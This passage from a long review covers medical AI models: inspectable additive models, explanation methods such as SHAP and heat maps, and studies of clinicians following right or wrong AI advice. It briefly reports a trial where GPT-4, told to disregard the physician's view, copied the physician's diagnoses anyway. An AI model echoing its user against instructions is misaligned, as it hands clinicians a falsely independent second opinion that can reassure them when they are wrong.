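They then estimated how the children would fare by assigning a value to each possible course of testing, treatment and illness. The average value was 0.950 with both versions. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, a change that Anderson and colleagues report as not statistically significant (p = 0.44). That p-value is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of 0.003 they give for the change, so the new version may have made outcomes slightly more equal. They based the values on what insurers and patients would pay, but cost was a poor stand-in for health in Obermeyer's study.

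## Explanations and models simple enough to inspect

The tests described so far compare a model's output with what happened to patients, so they can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. Researchers discovered how the pneumonia network handled asthma only because another program produced rules that people could read. Developers can make such faults easier to find by building an inspectable model, which a person can read in full, or by building an opaque model and using a second method to explain its output afterwards.

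### Reading and editing an additive model

The simplest inspectable models are points scores. CURB-65, which doctors use to judge how severe a case of pneumonia is, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A doctor can calculate the score without a computer and see exactly why a patient scored 3.

CURB-65 treats a 66-year-old and a 90-year-old alike. An additive model is more flexible because it learns a separate curve for each finding, then adds up the values it reads from the curves. The model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records in 2015 was of this type, with some extra terms for pairs of findings. This is a made-up version with three findings:

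| | Contribution to the log odds of death |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| Age | 0 up to age 50, rising to 0.8 at 70 and 1.5 at 85 |
| Low blood oxygen | 1.2 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |

For a 70-year-old with low oxygen and asthma, the full sum is −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.5, which corresponds to a risk of 18%. A doctor inspecting the model would check the age curve for odd dips or jumps, and would notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

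The team can then edit the model. Changing the asthma value from −0.5 to 0 raises this patient's predicted risk to 27% and doesn't affect predictions for people without asthma. Changing it to 0.5 raises the predicted risk to 38%. Doctors can't tell from the hospital records which value is right, so they have to choose one using other evidence.

Editing the asthma value after training is safer than deleting asthma from the data beforehand. Without that column, the model could learn the same pattern through related findings, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot.

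Some models are easier to inspect than others. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The pneumonia records had 46 findings, so a doctor could read an additive model of them one curve at a time but could hardly picture the whole model.

### Explanations added to an opaque model

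Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, describes several ways to explain a model that nobody can read. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A feature attribution gives each finding a share of the prediction. A counterfactual describes a small change to the patient's data that would change the answer, and an example-based explanation shows representative cases for comparison. Heat maps and attributions dominate. They appeared in 37 of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

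SHAP, a popular attribution method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose an opaque model gives these risks of death:

| Findings present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Low oxygen only | 20% |
| Confusion only | 16% |
| Both | 50% |

For a patient with both findings, the method has to divide up the 40-point rise from 10% to 50%:

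1. Add low oxygen first. The risk rises by 10 points, and adding confusion raises it by another 30.
2. Start again and add confusion first. The risk rises by 6 points, and adding low oxygen raises it by another 34.
3. Average the two results for each finding. Low oxygen gets (10 + 34) ÷ 2 = 22 points and confusion gets (30 + 6) ÷ 2 = 18.

The shares add up to 40, but subtracting a finding's share doesn't give the predicted risk without that finding. With normal oxygen, the model would predict a risk of 16%, not the 28% a doctor might get by subtracting low oxygen's share of 22 from 50. The figures differ because most of the rise comes from having both findings together, and the method splits that part equally between them. A counterfactual gives the 16% directly. Neither explanation is evidence that giving the patient oxygen would reduce the danger, since both describe the model and not the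 disease.

Ten findings can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the shares. It also has to fill in values for the findings it leaves out, which can produce combinations that no real patient could have.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. An explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray. A heat map that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful, and a doctor would be wrong to find it reassuring. A faithful map would highlight the corner, which would seem implausible to the doctor and warn them that the model is relying on the marker.

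Clinicians can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. Kelly and colleagues interviewed Danish psychologists, who found the model easier to trust when its attributions for and against each prediction matched their own reasoning. But an explanation that is unfaithful to the model could match their reasoning equally well.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, the simpler model correctly describes the pattern of scores but not how COMPAS produced them.

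Researchers can test heat maps for faithfulness by destroying what the model has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this by replacing the learned weights of image networks with random numbers. A faithful map should then change completely. Some methods passed, including Grad-CAM, the most common method in the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. Others produced nearly the same maps as before, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image.

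Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied this test and others to eight heat-map methods for chest X-rays in 2021. Five methods failed the random-weights test on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on images of pneumonia. Arun's team also checked whether the maps covered the abnormality that radiologists had marked, and whether retrained models produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one test. Missing the abnormality is weaker evidence against a method than failing the random-weights test, because the map might correctly show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

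Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of an image the network used, not how it used them. As a result, two maps that Rudin shows for one photograph of a dog look almost the same, though one is meant to explain why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute.

### Whether medicine should insist on inspectable models

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on inspectable models, and gives two main reasons. First, explanations of opaque models can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would itself be an inspectable model, making the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% is wrong. Second, inspectable models are usually almost as accurate as opaque ones when the data are a table of meaningful findings. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, needs more than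 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, was as accurate.

The second reason is weaker for some medical data. The pneumonia network ranked patients better than logistic regression did, although additive models can narrow such gaps. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in image recognition and that interpretability is harder to define for image models. One option is a network that compares parts of a new image with typical examples, but developers of a mammogram reader can't assume that it will be as accurate as a standard network.

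The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible for breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials proved the theory false. London would have hospitals use a model only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, and compare it with ordinary care in trials. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because choosing a simpler model that is less accurate means missing some patients' diagnoses.

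The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with local equipment and habits of care. A successful trial of a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next than a drug trial would be.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that accuracy doesn't help patients unless clinicians use the advice well. People are more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque, even when following it would give better results. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. This is possible, but Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which it happened. London also wants trials that measure benefit to patients, so such a trial could settle much of the disagreement.

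Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A bright patch on a heat map may cover both infected lung and the edge of the heart, so the doctor has to guess which one affected the model's output, and will naturally guess the one they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation inside and outside the original hospital, and oppose requiring explanations. Boris Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), caution against after-the-fact explanations and add that requiring explanations of opaque models currently means relying on them.

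Validation is the better guide to how often a model is right but, as the asthma case showed, it can't replace inspection altogether.

Another argument for explanations is that people need reasons in order to contest a decision. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explainability when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. A patient refused an intensive care bed can't dispute a bare number but, if told the reasons for it, could point out that their record lists a disease they never had. Such mistakes may be common. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error. This argument favours inspectable models over explanations added later, because an unfaithful explanation could lead the patient to dispute an entry that barely affected the result.

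### Experiments with clinicians

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch bad AI advice. The 457 participants, all hospital physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. After two cases without AI, they saw six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heat maps as explanations.

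One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

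The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. In the age example, the map pointed to signs of age, which the model was using, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, so an unfaithful map doesn't seem to have been the problem there. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

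Later evidence is mixed, and much of it is weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. Of 34 studies that measured decisions directly, 23 reported an improvement, but that count overstates the benefit of explanations. One of those improvements came from a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions alone, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with heat maps during real shifts and didn't change their diagnoses.

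Only six of the studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Both studies that found protection used displays designed to make clinicians stop and think, for example by presenting contrasting explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results in 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 found benefits, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the model too much.

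A study that shows clinicians only correct advice can't detect whether explanations make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Anything that makes clinicians more willing to agree with the model, including a meaningless explanation, would raise their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges this limitation.

Language models can write explanations for their answers, which might be easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, with or without help from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate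 than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer, which had little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason this way also improved its answers, from 75% correct to 80%. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

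The results for wrong answers are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard answer, so the reasoning apparently made them no better at rejecting mistakes. When GPT-4 instead listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time.

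*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four explanation layouts, including decision trees and highlighted text, on 22 general practitioners who each diagnosed 40 lung cases. The layout changed how much the doctors trusted the AI but had no significant effect on their accuracy. Average accuracy was above 95% even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for improvement. The study had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

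Inspectable models may not solve this problem. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Doctors know more about patients than the public does about apartment prices, but they have less time.

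### Finding faults before a model reaches patients

The evidence for explanations is stronger when developers use them to find and fix a model's faults before it is used than when clinicians use them to check its advice at the bedside. Caruana and colleagues read the curves of their additive model and found suspicious patterns that the original pneumonia team had missed. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and computer-altered images to examine models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They found that the models relied partly on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders, and that performance fell sharply on images from other hospitals.

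Rudin describes a similar experience outside medicine, in a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City. Different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

These are reports of successes, and teams that searched and found nothing are less likely to publish. The bedside evidence comes from better-designed experiments, but their results are less encouraging. In a controlled study, researchers could plant known faults in several models and count how many faults each team finds with and without explanations.

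Still, explanations probably work better for debugging than for guiding treatment. A developer can look at thousands of saliency maps and notice that they often highlight the same corner of the image. The developer can then cover that corner, run the model again and see whether its answers change, so an unfaithful map may waste some time but needn't mislead anyone for long. A doctor sees one map for one patient and usually can't run that test before deciding on treatment.

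## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

Clinicians usually have to accept or reject a model's advice without knowing whether it is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clinician can rely on the model too much or too little, and may do both on the same day.

To measure reliance, researchers can ask for a first judgement, show the advice, then ask for a final answer. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used this procedure with dermatologists and calculated two rates:

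- Switching rate: among cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the final answer was right.
- Keeping rate: among cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the final answer was still right.

They call the switching rate relative AI reliance and the keeping rate relative self-reliance. A doctor who copied every answer from the software would have a switching rate of 100% and a keeping rate of 0%, and a doctor who ignored it would have the reverse. Either rate is therefore easy to maximise alone, so a high value on one is hard to interpret without the other.

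A low keeping rate is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, while a low switching rate is a sign of under-reliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject a model's advice "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias.

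### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to give mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps determine the patient's follow-up care. They chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

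| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists coped better with wrong AI suggestions, but they still made many errors. The most senior group, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

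Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but the study did not test them without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. The gap therefore doesn't show how much wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. Some of the errors may also have mattered little to patients. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, counted categories 1 and 2 as the same answer because both mean a benign result.

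A smaller study published in July 2026 did include unaided reading, and it used a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers interpreted 60 exams without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these exams slightly less closely when they used the software.

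The same readers did better with AI, though, on 14 healthy women whose exams the software had wrongly marked. They cleared 21% of these exams without AI and 39% with it. One possible reason is that the software gives each mark a suspicion score, and a mark with a score of 10 out of 100 may be more reassuring than alarming. Another is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, so it could also explain part of the fall in cancers found. The study can't separate these explanations because every reader worked without AI first.

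*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms misled readers in a study of nine people looking for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the software had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't show that experts are unaffected.

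Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make errors harder to spot. A trial in Pakistan tested this with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how these models work and how to evaluate their output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

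*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 85% for physicians given error-free suggestions and 73% for those given some wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The averages seem to cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger. Physicians given some wrong suggestions also chose the correct top diagnosis less often, in 76% of cases compared with 91%.

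As in the first mammography experiment, no group worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore reflects both the harm from bad advice and the lack of the good advice that the other group received. The trial also can't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that every participant had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

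Some of this deference would also occur with advice from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing a colleague's opinion with a model's would therefore not necessarily increase a hospital's total deference to wrong advice, although a model is available for far more decisions than a colleague is.

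### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice a bad model once they saw what happened to their patients. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, and the physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

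The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 70 on average for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the rest, when the correct rating was 50 for both. So they overestimated the drug in the group where they had followed the label and used it more, while their rating for the other group was close to correct.

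The likely reason is that physicians who followed the label left few patients untreated, and so had little evidence against it. A physician who treats 27 of 30 highly sensitive patients sees about 19 recover, but has only three untreated patients to show how many would have recovered anyway. Something similar happened in the pneumonia records, where intensive treatment hid how dangerous asthma could be. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

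It was reasonable for the physicians to trust the label at first, since they had no other information about a patient. In practice, a doctor would also have a history, an examination and test results. But feedback would be slower and less clear than a message about whether the patient recovered, so bedside experience seems a poor substitute for properly testing the model.

### Ignoring correct advice

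The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues made the opposite mistake. Each of the 223 participants judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant by moving a slider from 0 to 100. They then saw what was presented as an AI system's advice and could move the slider again. The researchers had made the advice wrong for five of the 24 lesions, and they truthfully told participants that the system was about 80% accurate.

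| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (nearly 100%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (1%) |

The first row gives the switching rate and the second gives the keeping rate. The 10% switching rate suggests that the 86% keeping rate reflects dermatologists mostly sticking with their first answer, rather than good judgement. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while copying the software every time would have given 79%. A dermatologist who always chose correctly between their own answer and the software's could have reached 90%, because both were wrong in the remaining cases.

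The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were, because answers between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the advice seriously but was counted as failing to switch. The rule also made it easier to change from right to wrong than the reverse, since a correct answer only had to move into the middle range to become wrong.

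Küper and colleagues also measured how far the slider moved, which avoids this problem. The weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist starts at 30, the advice is 80 and the final answer is 35, the weight is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. That was about the average in the experiment. The weight was significantly higher for right advice than for wrong advice, but both figures round to 0.1.

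Dermatologists who trusted the system more had a higher switching rate and a lower keeping rate. Trust made them follow advice more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Raising trust would have helped in this experiment because the software was more accurate than its users, but it would do harm where users are more accurate than the software.

Under-reliance may also explain a well-known result with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He or she reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.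 They may also have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. The trial didn't measure which happened.

### Showing how far to trust each answer

Dratsch and colleagues suggest displaying the software's confidence to guard against automation bias. As with abstention, this can help only if confidence tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. Suppose a model advises on 100 patients and is wrong about 20. A low-confidence warning appears for 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones.

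| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light on | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| Warning light off | 6 | 64 | 9% |

A doctor with limited time could concentrate on the 30 answers with a warning. But if 6 of them were wrong and 24 were right, the error rate would be 20% with or without a warning, and the warnings wouldn't help the doctor find the errors.

The dermatologists saw advice such as "83% malignant", but Küper and colleagues had set every percentage at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so wrong advice looked as certain as right advice. In this experiment, a percentage alone did not help the dermatologists much, but the experiment did not test how they would have used an informative one.

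Advice can also change how confident clinicians are in their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. When they changed a category, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so the change seems to reflect reassurance more than a second look at the image.

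The most encouraging trial of a warning signal so far comes from Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation they could choose to open. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. A randomly chosen group also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The second was a rating of that recommendation's accuracy, averaged across three language models from different families and shown with a coloured light.

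According to the trial's registry entry, Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), the light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard caution.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from slight to large. The leading diagnosis made up most of a case's score. It was worth up to 18 points, while each of the other items was worth at most one.

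Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't separate the effect of the coloured light from that of the reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so the cues might have helped physicians reject errors, accept sound recommendations, or both.

A bigger worry is that the researchers inserted artificial errors into one model's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. Language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake about the same patient. All three might then endorse a wrong answer, and the doctor would see a green light. A trial using ChatGPT's own mistakes would be a harder test of the signal.

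There is less evidence for other kinds of warning. A general warning that a model makes mistakes doesn't help clinicians identify which answers are wrong. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on respiratory failure, withholding doubtful predictions prevented some errors but led clinicians to undertreat.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

The radiologists in the first mammography experiment could see the suggestion while rating each image, whereas the dermatologists gave their own answer before seeing any advice. The radiologists followed wrong advice much more often. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but this difference in timing could be part of the reason.

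A dermatology study led by Orson Xu, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared showing participants an AI's recommendation before and after they formed their own opinion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both primary care physicians and members of the public deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, although the physicians were better than medical students at resisting wrong advice.

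A trial from the same year complicates the apparent lesson that doctors should always judge first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases as Goh and colleagues and again used GPT-4, this time instructing it to collaborate. The model listed its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, and pointed out where they disagreed and the evidence for each view. One group of physicians saw the model's opinion before answering, and the other group saw it afterward.

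| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI than without it, whether they saw it first or second. The 3-point difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to a treatment decision.

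These results are consistent with Xu's. If seeing the advice first makes physicians defer to it more, they should do better when the advice is usually better than their own answer, as it was here. The same deference would lower their scores with a weaker model, or on cases where the model tends to fail. A hospital therefore needs to know how the model and its own doctors compare on the patients in question before it decides whether to show the advice first.

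The gain from 75% to 82% may also overstate the AI's effect. The score without AI came from physicians' first answers, before they saw the AI's output, so some of their improvement could have come from returning to the case. On the second look, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, yet nearly all participants said the tool had increased their confidence.

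Letting the physician go first had another drawback, because the model copied the physician. In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its list contained all three of the physician's eventual first-choice diagnoses only 3% of the time. When the physician went first and typed in an answer, the figure was 48%, even though the model had instructions to disregard the physician's view. A copied second opinion may reassure a physician who is wrong. The obvious remedy is for the software to complete its assessment before it receives the physician's answer, but display that assessment only afterwards. The two opinions would then be independent, and the physician would still have thought about the case before seeing the software's assessment.

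That arrangement resembles the German breast screening programme described earlier, in which two radiologists read each mammogram before the software's result could send it to a meeting. It wouldn't work for a sepsis alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody is assessing, so the nurse inevitably sees the model's result first.

### What planted errors can show about practice

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and the researchers planted errors in the advice. A well-tested model may make too few mistakes for a study to rely on them, and letting wrong advice affect real patients would be unethical. Planting errors at random also shows that the advice caused the change in decisions, because the cases with wrong advice are otherwise no harder than the rest.

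What such an experiment can't give directly is the overall effect of a model in practice, because the researchers choose how often it is wrong. The share of wrong advice was 21% for the dermatologists, 30% in the main part of the first mammography experiment and 50% for the physicians who received flawed or colour-coded recommendations in Pakistan. But the results can be adjusted for a different error rate, e:

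change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice

Right advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 7.1. The software was wrong on 21% of lesions in the experiment, which gives an overall gain of 1 point. If it were wrong on only 5%, the gain would be 2.6 points, and above an error rate of about 31%, the dermatologists would be more accurate without it. This calculation treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad, but dermatologists would not.

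It also assumes that people behave the same way at any error rate, which is doubtful. Doctors who see a mistake every few cases may stay alert, while those who see one a month may stop checking, so an experiment with frequent errors could understate automation bias. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, which could make the experiment overstate the bias, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

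Küper and colleagues also chose the lesions with wrong advice at random, whereas real software is more likely to fail on lesions that look ambiguous. Dermatologists find many of those hard too, so their first judgements would be correct less often and they would be less likely to notice the software's mistakes.

A written case leaves out much of what a doctor would do after disagreeing with a model. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases supplied the history, examination and test results, which real doctors must gather themselves. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can ask the patient another question, order a test or call a colleague. If the doctor has doubts, these steps might catch many errors that get through in an experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving physicians suggestions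 while they were still questioning simulated patients, and it too found signs of over-reliance.

Evidence from real care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients and checks whether physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA were adopting its text. A program trained to tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without PreA did no better than chance. The notes also didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is some reassurance that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored it, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

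## Confidence in answers written by language models

A risk score gives a doctor one number, which a hospital can check against what happened to past patients. A language model asked about a patient with chest pain might name four possible causes, recommend two tests, suggest a drug dose and say when to call a cardiologist. No single probability describes an answer like that. If it makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right regardless of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Even that figure isn't very useful, because it counts every error equally, and a wrong dose matters far more than a slightly outdated statistic.

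An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. For example, every sentence in an answer about a painful, swollen leg could be true, but the patient could die if it never mentions a blood clot. A method that rates only the claims in the answer would miss this omission. A language model may also change its advice when a doctor describes the same patient differently, whereas a risk score gives the same output whenever staff enter the same findings.

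### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks is a rough measure of its confidence.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested this measure on nine models, using 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 89% of its answers correct. Its token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. For every 1,000 questions, its results work out roughly like this:

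| | Probability of about 100% | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 703 | 187 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 96 |

A doctor who double-checked only the 283 answers in the right-hand column would find 96 of the 110 errors. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so the cut-off would probably work a little less well on new ones. The signal was weaker in smaller models, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini.

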